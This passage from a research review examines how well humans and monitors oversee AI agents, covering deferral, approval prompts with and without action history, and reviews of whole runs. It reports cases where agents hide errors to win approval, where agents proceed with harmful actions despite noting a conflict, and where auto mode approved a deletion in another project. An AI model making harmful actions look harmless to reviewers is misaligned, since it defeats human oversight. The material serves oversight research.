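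Extra concentration did not protect the clinicians, although Bondi and colleagues suspected it was why the notice helped in their study. The clinicians also seem to have noticed that these cases were hard. Their average difficulty rating, on a four-point scale, rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 under deferral, yet they missed more illnesses. Expertise is a weaker explanation for the difference between the studies, because the two wildlife specialists also did better with the notice.

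In another experiment, the notice made no difference. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. One group saw images that an AI had delegated to people and knew it, another saw delegated images without knowing, and a control group saw a random selection. Both delegation groups did equally well, and better than the control group, because the AI had learned where people were likely to be right and gave them images that suited them. The notice may have had no effect because it applied to every image, so people could not use it to identify unusually hard ones.

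Depending on the experiment, telling people that the AI abstained has raised accuracy, left it unchanged or coincided with more false negatives. The number of predictions is the most convincing single explanation for the clinicians' result, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### Simulations that reuse old decisions

Most evaluations of deferral, like the breast-screening simulations, reuse decisions that people made without AI. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) did this in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, using 414 chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a life-threatening lung condition.

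The AI's answer was used for the X-rays it was sure about, and an existing physician reading was used for the other 20.8 percent. This combination was right on 86.9 percent of X-rays, compared with 84.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.8 percent for physicians alone. No physician was told that the AI had deferred, because they had all finished their readings before the AI was used.

The advantage over the AI alone depends on how well physicians read the uncertain X-rays. They were right on 69.8 percent of them and the AI on 59.6 percent, which gives a gain of

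$$0.208\times(0.698-0.596)\approx 0.021$$

or about 2 points overall. If being told of the deferral lowered the physicians' accuracy by 7 points, the size of the clinicians' drop in treatment accuracy, the gain would shrink to about 0.7 points. If it lowered their accuracy by 1 point, as it did for diagnoses, the gain would hardly change. A notice that helped as much as it did with the camera traps would raise the gain to almost 3 points. The archived readings cannot show which of these would happen, and there is no standard correction to apply.

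Such a simulation can also misjudge which kinds of error people will make. For the clinicians' hard conditions, old decisions would have predicted a treatment false negative rate of 31 percent, but the rate under deferral was 42 percent. A hospital that considers missed illness worse than needless treatment could choose a deferral system because of the lower figure. Developers would face the same problem if they used labels from an ordinary annotation task to estimate how well people review an agent's commands, because such labels do not show whether an approval prompt makes people more or less suspicious.

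The choice of which cases to defer can change people's judgement too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The researchers drew the images from the same two pools each time and varied only the proportions. Participants were right on 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but on 62 percent when nine in ten were. In both unbalanced sets, people did worse on the more common kind. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt correct answers after giving the same answer many times in a row, although the analysis behind this explanation was exploratory.

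Deferral systems can easily produce such lopsided sets. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays with a rare positive finding. The methods deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the positive cases but only about 10 percent of cases overall. A new deferral rule can therefore change the accuracy of the people who review the deferred cases, even if they read the same images and nobody shows them a notice.

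A more reliable approach is to collect decisions under both conditions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, study when to show people extra information, such as an AI's prediction. They give each case to at least two people, one with the information and one without, and estimate the chance of error in each condition. With D = 0 for hiding the information and D = 1 for showing it, they write the chance of error on a case x as

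$$r_D(x)=\sum_y \Pr(Y=y\mid x)\;\Pr(A(D)\neq y\mid x,\,Y=y)$$

Here Y is the right answer and A(D) is the person's answer. The sum weights the error rate for each possible right answer by how likely that answer is. The benefit of showing the information is r₀(x) − r₁(x), and the best policy shows it where the benefit is positive and largest, within the budget. Because the method estimates errors separately for each right answer, it could detect that people miss more illnesses even when their overall accuracy stays the same. The same design would work for a deferral notice, with D = 1 when the person sees one.

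The method requires more human judgements than an archive does, and it assumes that a person's answer depends only on what they see in the current case. The galaxy experiment casts doubt on that assumption. If people's answers also depend on the preceding cases, researchers have to test them on realistic sequences, with each kind of case in the proportion the deferral system would send.

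## Approving one agent action with and without its history

In the experiments with photographs and patients, people judged roughly the same case as the model did. But an approval prompt usually shows only one step of the agent's trajectory. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by giving four groups of reviewers different amounts of information about the actions they judged.

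In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The file contains rows the user had said not to share, but the request looks harmless because the user allows this tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary.

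### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if a reviewer can recognize it from the proposed action and its arguments, the exact values the agent passes to a tool, such as a file name or an address. Sending a file to someone the user has ruled out is a local violation. They call a violation cumulative if a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the action to earlier steps or to the material a file came from. An interface that highlights the recipient helps reviewers catch a file going to the wrong person, but it doesn't help them catch the problem with the invoice file, which is going to the right person.

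Reviewers need to know the user's restrictions in either case, because an address doesn't show whether the user has ruled it out. Users who review their own agent may remember what they asked for, but a colleague who reviews it for them has to read the restrictions somewhere.

Sometimes the missing fact is in a file that the prompt names but doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, users had approved actions from prompts that showed a command but not its effects on their files. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

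Saved permissions can hide even more. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who permanently allows an agent to search files while it is looking for prices in a sales folder. The software later lets the agent search the user's entire home directory because it checks only the name of the tool, which is the same for both searches.

### Why no reviewer can be right on both

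Suppose an agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor in ten separate tasks, with an identical approval prompt each time. In nine of the tasks the file contains only totals, and in one it contains raw rows.

| What the reviewer does | Nine files with totals | One file with raw rows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every time | Right | Wrong | 90% |
| Refuses every time | Wrong | Right | 10% |
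| Refuses half the time, at random | Right half the time | Right half the time | 50% on average |

Because the prompts are identical, the reviewer will, on average, refuse the harmful request as often as the harmless ones. The catch rate therefore equals the false refusal rate, so the miss rate m and the false refusal rate f add up to 1. Training the reviewer or letting them rest can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

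Most prompts give away something, so the limit is usually less severe. If o stands for everything the reviewer sees, then for any reviewer

$$m+f\;\geq\;\sum_{o}\min\big\{\Pr(o\mid\text{harmful}),\;\Pr(o\mid\text{legitimate})\big\}$$

The sum m + f has a lower limit because the reviewer must approve or refuse every prompt. Approving a prompt adds its share of the harmful actions to m, the fraction of harmful actions approved. Refusing it adds its share of the legitimate actions to f, the fraction of legitimate actions refused. The reviewer reaches the limit by choosing the smaller addition for each prompt. The limit is 1 if harmful and legitimate actions produce the same prompts in the same proportions, and 0 if they never share a prompt. Adding the history splits one ambiguous prompt into several more specific ones, which can lower the limit but never raise it. In the example, a line stating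 what report.csv contains lowers it from 1 to 0.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses a similar ceiling to evaluate explanations of AI predictions. The ceiling is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each state of the world and always chooses the best action. Nobody restricted to the same signals can do better on average.

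This limit complicates the deferral rule, which compares the agent's chance of being right on a case with the reviewer's. The agent has the trajectory, but the reviewer responds only to the prompt. A reviewer who always approves the auditor request is right in 90 percent of these cases but wrong whenever the file contains raw rows. Asking this reviewer adds nothing if the agent cannot tell whether the file contains raw rows, and an agent that can tell should include that in the prompt.

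Sometimes neither the agent nor the user has enough information to decide alone. Suppose the user is equally likely to want to send totals or raw rows, and the file is equally likely to contain either one. The agent knows what is in the file but not what the user wants, and the user knows what they want but not what is in the file. Each can be right only half the time, so it makes no difference which of them decides. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) contains a general version of this example, in which no deferral rule does better than 50 percent but a model with both pieces of information is always right. A prompt that states what the file contains would also let the user decide correctly every time.

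Learning-to-defer methods usually treat the reviewer's information as fixed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both who decides and what extra information that person receives. For a given expert, a source of information is worth providing exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for using it. For an approval prompt, that penalty would account for the reviewer's reading time.

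The share of innocent-looking prompts that come from harmful cases can also change. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train an AI on the judgements of people who see only part of its work. In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors doesn't know whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If users assume the best when they see no errors, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. An agent trained on its reviewers' approvals could similarly learn to make harmful actions look harmless in its prompts, and a reviewer who was once right to approve nine times in ten would then be right less often.

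### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions, half of which were unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The actions came from workflows of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

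The simplest interface showed only a short description of the action. A second added the exact arguments. A third also showed the user's original policy and a chronological log of every earlier event. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the consequence of the action. For the invoices, it quoted the user's restriction and stated above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It highlighted the events that supported this statement but did not label the action a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the action with the restriction.

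| What volunteers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, policy and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Comprehension is the share of questions about the situation that volunteers answered correctly. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better with each step. Both interfaces with a history took more effort to use, each averaging about 44 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

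### The value of more information

The miss rate fell by 30.8 points from the simplest interface to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. Showing the exact arguments accounted for 11.7 points, and showing the policy and log together accounted for 10.8.

Volunteers received the policy and the log at the same time, so the design can't separate the effects of the two. This matters for people who review their own agent, because they may remember the restrictions they set, such as asking for totals only. The volunteers had not written the restrictions, and the first two interfaces did not show them. The miss rates of 55.0 and 43.3 percent may therefore be too high for people who review their own agent, and are more relevant to those who review one on someone else's behalf.

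False refusals also increased, from 8.3 to 14.2 percent, so volunteers with more information were more willing to refuse overall. Under a standard model from signal detection theory, volunteers with the short description would have caught about 57 percent of the unsafe actions, instead of 45 percent, if they had kept the same skill but refused as readily as those with the consequence display. The consequence group caught 75.8 percent. By this estimate, roughly three-fifths of the improvement came from being better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and the rest from being more willing to refuse.

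The results also suggest that the prompts without the history were not completely ambiguous. Two-thirds of the unsafe actions were cumulative. If all of these had produced the same prompts as legitimate actions, the miss and false refusal rates would have added up to at least about 0.67. They added up to 0.63 with the short description, a gap that chance could explain, but to 0.53 with the exact arguments. Some of the arguments probably revealed a cumulative violation, perhaps through a file name. The history should help more than it did here where real prompts contain fewer such clues.

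Whether these improvements justify asking a person depends on the losses involved. In the invented example from the start of the report, one action in a hundred was harmful, and dropping the action without asking had an expected loss of 4.95. With the error rates from this study, the expected loss from asking would be about 6.9 with the short description, 5.8 with the exact arguments, 4.87 with the log and 4.1 with the consequence display. Asking would be worthwhile only with the interfaces that include a history, and only barely with the log.

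This calculation uses the same penalty for every review, although the log took more than twice as long to read as the short description. If the penalty were proportional to the median review time, dropping the action would have a lower total penalty than asking with any of the four interfaces. Longer reading may also tire a reviewer who gets many prompts, but a session of about 20 minutes was too short to test this.

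### The value of organizing it

The log and the consequence display contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts were organized. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence display. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, trial order, and differences between volunteers and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect, or a small harm.

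The effect on legitimate actions is just as uncertain. After adjustment, volunteers approved 1.7 points fewer of them with the consequence display, with an interval from 10.9 points fewer to 7.5 more. The clearest benefit was speed, as decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the display, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

A larger experiment could settle the question. If the true reduction is about 8 points, a study of the same design would need roughly 90 people per interface to have an 80 percent chance of an interval that excludes zero. This is a rough estimate based on the width of the published interval.

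Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed entirely from facts the decision-maker already has cannot improve an ideal decision, so reorganizing the log can only help by getting real people to use facts they would otherwise overlook or fail to connect. The log contained the evidence for a correct answer, but volunteers who read it were right only 77.5 percent of the time. The consequence display raised this to 80.8 percent. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions, so large gains from explanations seem unlikely.

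### Which violations people still approved

Hossain and colleagues also compared the log with the consequence display for different kinds of unsafe action. These kinds overlap, so an action can count in more than one row.

| Kind of unsafe action | Approved with the log | Approved with the consequence display |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Local violation | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
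| Any violation in a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation that depends on links across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Volunteers missed cumulative violations more often than local ones, even with all the facts on the screen. The consequence display did comparatively well on long workflows, where a log takes the most work to read, but it did not help with violations that depended on links across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of several files, and that a diagram might work better.

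That explanation is plausible, but the numbers are too small to support it, and a change of two or three decisions would alter the result. Volunteers with the log also missed only 23 percent of these multi-step violations, compared with 36 percent of all cumulative ones, so the consequence display had less room to improve accuracy.

The comparison leaves out the two simpler interfaces. In theory, the history should help much more with cumulative violations than with local ones, but the published breakdown is not enough to confirm this.

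The study had only 20 people per interface, so a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could shift a group's average. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The volunteers knew they were in a study and met an unsafe request every other time, which probably made them more suspicious than someone who meets one in a hundred. Miss rates in real use could therefore be higher for all four interfaces, and the differences between them could change.

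### When software has to find the consequence

The consequence statements in the study were always correct. In a working system, a monitor would have to produce them by recording the agent's actions and tracking which files came from which sources. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor separately on 120 unsafe actions, and it flagged 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. A reviewer would get no warning about some cumulative violations, and might trust the display too much because it is usually right. Hossain and colleagues propose testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

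Removing parts of the monitor also separated the effect of the policy from that of the history, which the experiment with volunteers did not do. Without its record of how earlier steps had changed the situation, the monitor caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without the links between files and their sources, it caught 48. Without the user's policy, it caught 30, and its false alarms on 120 legitimate actions rose from 5 to 15. Removing either the policy or the record of earlier steps therefore made the monitor miss more than half of the cumulative violations it had caught when intact. People may not depend equally on the two, since they can guess that raw invoice rows are sensitive.

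The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it did, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor could handle the clear cases itself and, when it lacks evidence, refer the case to a person with a note of what is missing.

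### Other evidence on context

Few other experiments on approvals have varied how much of the history reviewers see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for example, participants in all three conditions read the same descriptions of the agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They hypothesize that a preview of an action's effects would improve decisions, but leave this for others to test.

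Li and colleagues varied the permission prompt in a study with 16 people. The usual version let people allow an action once, always allow it, or refuse it. The other version let them limit a permission, for example to a particular folder. People chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with the version that allowed limits and 13.3 percent with the usual one. The researchers recorded which permissions people granted and which version they preferred, but not whether their decisions were right.

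People may ignore an agent's history even when it is on the screen. In a browser game created by Alex Wauters, players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 of their decisions. Kelly's *AI Agent Permissions*, an article for a company that sells approval software, reports that players approved 52.5 percent of the harmful commands that were hidden behind the name of a script, compared with 28.4 percent of other attempts to send data out. The game had printed the script's contents in a log directly above the prompt. The players were in a hurry and the two sets of commands may have differed in other ways, but showing people a log does not guarantee that they read it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that when people check whole runs, a clearer layout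 can help them find errors faster but can also make them overconfident.

Reviewers may also remain unsure what the user authorized. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had permission for each of 106 changes to office data. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 changes had no clear majority for yes or no. The majority matched the reference answer for 72 of the other 78 changes. In the remaining six, it accepted a change the user had not authorized. Most approval prompts have no "unsure" button, so a reviewer with the same doubts has to guess.

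Automated reviewers make similar errors when they judge steps in isolation. *iOSWorld* (2026) compares two AI judges that scored how well phone agents had met a task's requirements. The judge that scored each step separately accepted 188 requirements that human graders had rejected, while the judge that saw the whole trajectory accepted 79. Li and colleagues found a more extreme example when they replayed 50 real coding sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether an action is safe enough to run without asking. Auto mode stopped only 6 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and the model approved the deletion because deleting a local file is usually acceptable. Li and colleagues defined these boundaries themselves, and auto mode was not designed to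 enforce them, so many of the 285 approvals may have done no harm.

The most direct way to measure the value of history is to compare pairs of tasks that differ in a single earlier fact, as *SEAM* (2026) does for AI agents. In one harmful task, an agent books an MRI for a patient whose pacemaker is listed on a different screen, and a matching task is harmless. When models saw all the relevant pages and had to answer without reasoning first, they said to stop on 62 to 73 percent of the harmful tasks but also on 38 to 44 percent of the harmless ones. With reasoning, agents often noticed the danger and went ahead anyway. They had written down the conflict in about 50 to 87 percent of the runs in which they did harm, depending on the model and its settings. An approval prompt could have shown a reviewer what the agent wrote.

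The same method would work for people. If both tasks in a pair end in the same prompt, reviewers who see only the prompt should refuse the harmful and harmless versions equally often. If reviewers who also see the history refuse the two versions at different rates, the difference would be due to the history alone.

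## Checking an agent's whole run

Reviewers who saw the history behind a pending action caught more violations than those who saw only the action, but they still missed many. Other experiments gave people the record of an entire run and asked whether the agent had done the task correctly. These participants judged finished or ongoing runs and mostly did not approve or refuse single actions, so their error rates do not apply directly to approval prompts. The experiments do measure how well people find an error when they have the evidence.

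*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72 percent of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. A person reading the record would have had the same chance to notice it.

### Supervising a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, describes three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company. The interface lists the agent's plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

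In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so a failure means the person and the agent together reached a wrong result.

| Task | Failed attempts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart had only two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
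| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed a child's ticket price |

The agent guessed the child's price in six attempts at the aquarium task. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The failure rates therefore include both people who missed an error and people who noticed it but couldn't correct it. In the pizza task, the participant read the log and believed it, but the log was wrong.

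### Three ways to summarize a run

Participants complained that the full record was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation design was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification was a checklist of the answer's requirements and a list of assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum membership need not cover guests.

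Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the summaries to judge finished runs. The full record was always open beside the summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The wrong-answer percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so only six judgements separate the best design from the worst. Each design also had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been the hardest. Participants could answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

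Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a graph of the run, in which each box opened to show a step's inputs and outputs. They showed 20 people finished runs that all contained an error. Participants recognized the failure in 7 of 23 sessions when they had a chat window, a progress checklist and the agent's output, and in 15 of 23 when they could also open the graph.

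The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one run, the agent never wrote the non-fiction books to a third spreadsheet page, so the graph lacked a branch, and all five participants who had the graph recognized the failure. In another, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location. Three of six participants with the graph recognized this failure, compared with two of six without it. The study included no correct runs, so it is unclear whether the graph made people better at telling correct runs from failed ones or just more suspicious.

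### A faster interface that found no more errors

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record, linking each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how widely individual scores vary. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, give the formula as

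$$g=J\times\frac{M_2-M_1}{S}$$

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, S is the standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When participants found an error, they took 270.8 seconds on average with the ordinary interface and 229.6 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and J about 0.97, so

$$g\approx 0.97\times\frac{229.6-270.8}{61.7}\approx -0.65$$

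The minus sign means the new interface took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, although Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau advise against applying these labels rigidly.

| Outcome | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when participants found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
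| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when they missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide because so few people took part. The interval for time runs from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower, and the one for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the rise in confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgements as independent although several came from the same person.

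The published averages also show that participants found 13 of 24 errors with each interface. Participants gave two more right answers out of 48 with the new interface, both because they rejected fewer correct outputs.

The researchers suspect that the checklist contributed to the false confidence. It put a green check mark beside a requirement whenever the agent recorded having met it, even if it hadn't. But faster checking does not always have this effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers faster when they had either relevant passages from the source or an AI-written explanation, with no overall loss of accuracy or change in confidence. For answers that combined several pieces of information, they were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the source document.

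### Silent and visible defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read, run and edit the agent's code and question the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automated checks before they could hand it over. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

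Each participant received six programs, of which two were correct, two had a silent defect and two had a visible one. A silent defect broke a requirement but passed the checks, while a visible defect failed them and had a comment explaining the problem. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and refunds. The silently defective version ignored refunds. A participant could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total was not zero.

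Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They recognized four more but failed to fix them, so they found 32 in total, or 45 percent. The higher figure is closer to a catch rate, because a reviewer can reject faulty work without knowing how to repair it.

Participants readily identified the visible defects. Dissanayake and colleagues do not give a detection rate for them, but it would be a poor measure of participants' judgement, since nobody could continue until the checks passed.

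A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the evidence that the effect fades that quickly is weak.

After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions were right. They then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it targeted the requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement may come from practice.

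Programmers with more experience did better too. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found no link between experience and accuracy in a larger study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Their 86 programmers judged single lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result, so the two studies may have tested different skills. There is therefore little evidence that a reviewer's job seniority predicts their accuracy.

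### Why people miss errors they could find

In the study of summaries, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that visiting the website and its staff directory seemed logical. But an agent can make a mistake in any step of a sensible plan, and a summary of the plan can hide it. Participants also felt lost without the process, and went back to the full record more often with the specification than with the other designs.

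*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect whether people accept single answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Participants knew too little to solve the problems themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. An explanation arguing that the answer was right raised acceptance of right answers from 61 to 75 percent and of wrong answers from about 53 to 58 percent. With arguments both for and against, participants accepted 68 percent of right answers and about 47 percent of wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy rates. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that a record should include reasons to doubt the agent's work as well as reasons to accept it.

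People also run checks that cannot reveal the error. In the coding study, participants went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent whether its code was right. Participants tested something specific to the requirements in 40 tasks and obtained evidence of the defect in 35, but in five of those 35 they did not recognize what it meant. Most failures therefore happened before participants had any evidence of the defect.

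Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some mistook a passing test for a general guarantee. The right check depends on how the error arose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* classified 44 runs as failures of verification, but 16 of them began with a wrong decision and another 16 with a fabricated fact. Testing the output more thoroughly might reveal a wrong decision, while catching a fabricated fact may require looking for the source of the claim.

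Comparing sources seems to work better than inspecting one. In the study by Wu, Wang and colleagues, participants who looked only at the output judged 1 of 10 runs correctly. Those who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose how to check, so part of the difference may come from how careful they were.

A third difficulty is that people change their minds about what counts as correct. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that good enough. In the aquarium task, three participants noticed that prices varied by day but disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Some participants added to their order after seeing the menu. The researchers adjusted their scoring to follow such changes, and in the later studies used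 only questions with a definite answer.

Learning to defer scores the person's answer M against a fixed right answer y. When users revise their goals during a run, y changes too, so a decision that looks like a reviewer's error may reflect a new preference. Past approvals are then unreliable training data unless someone also records what the user wanted at the time. This matters more for work that only has to be good enough than for a clear violation, such as sending private data to a stranger.

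### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

A system could simply ask reviewers how sure they are and use the answer as an estimate of their accuracy. For that to work, the ratings would have to be calibrated. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives a definition for deferral systems. If t(x) is the estimated chance that the person is right on case x, then for every value c,

$$\Pr\big(M=y\mid t(x)=c\big)=c$$

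Among cases with an estimate of 80 percent, for example, the person should be right 80 percent of the time.

The coding participants' ratings fell far short of this standard on silent defects. They gave a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. At most 45 percent of their confident answers were right, and that assumes they also gave a 4 or 5 in all 28 tasks where they fixed the defect. Their confidence also didn't show which defects were difficult. It averaged 4.08 in the hardest task, where they fixed 1 of 12 defects, and 4.50 in the easiest, where they fixed 9 of 12.

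Kaufman and colleagues found the same problem with single lines of code. Programmers recognized 74 percent of correct lines but only 49 percent of incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. They were more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none, but no more accurate.

The interface can change how well people's confidence ratings indicate whether an answer is right. With the ordinary Magentic-UI record, participants who accepted an answer had an average confidence of 5.05 out of 7 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. Each interface had only 11 wrongly accepted answers, but the reversal suggests that developers would have to recalibrate the ratings whenever they redesigned the interface.

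Calibration alone would not show whether a reviewer catches harmful actions. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread and always reports 99 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every harmful action.

A reviewer also gives the rating after the review, so it can't help the agent decide whether to ask for one. It could help a system decide when to call a second reviewer, but the ratings may not identify most of the people who need one. In the coding study, sending every review rated 3 or below to someone else would have covered only 9 of the 43 missed defects.

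Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on a five-point scale they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, since people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others. Participants also spent more time on defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on those they missed. But fixing a defect takes time, and finding one may convince people that they were thorough, so success may partly explain both differences.

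Training may improve people's confidence ratings. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that a calibration exercise brought people's self-confidence closer to their accuracy. The feedback in the coding study did not have this effect, although participants found more defects afterwards. Their average confidence on silent defects was 4.17 before they saw their results and 4.09 after.

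## Coding-agent permission prompts: how many dangerous commands people catch

A permission prompt interrupts a developer who is busy with something else, unlike a review of a whole run, which people sit down to do. The prompt may be one of dozens or hundreds that day. Most published figures on how people answer these prompts come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. They include a controlled test of how often people refuse a dangerous command.

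### Why a high approval rate is not a miss rate

In spring 2026, Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they accepted 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. With q for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false refusal rate, the share of prompts that a reviewer refuses is

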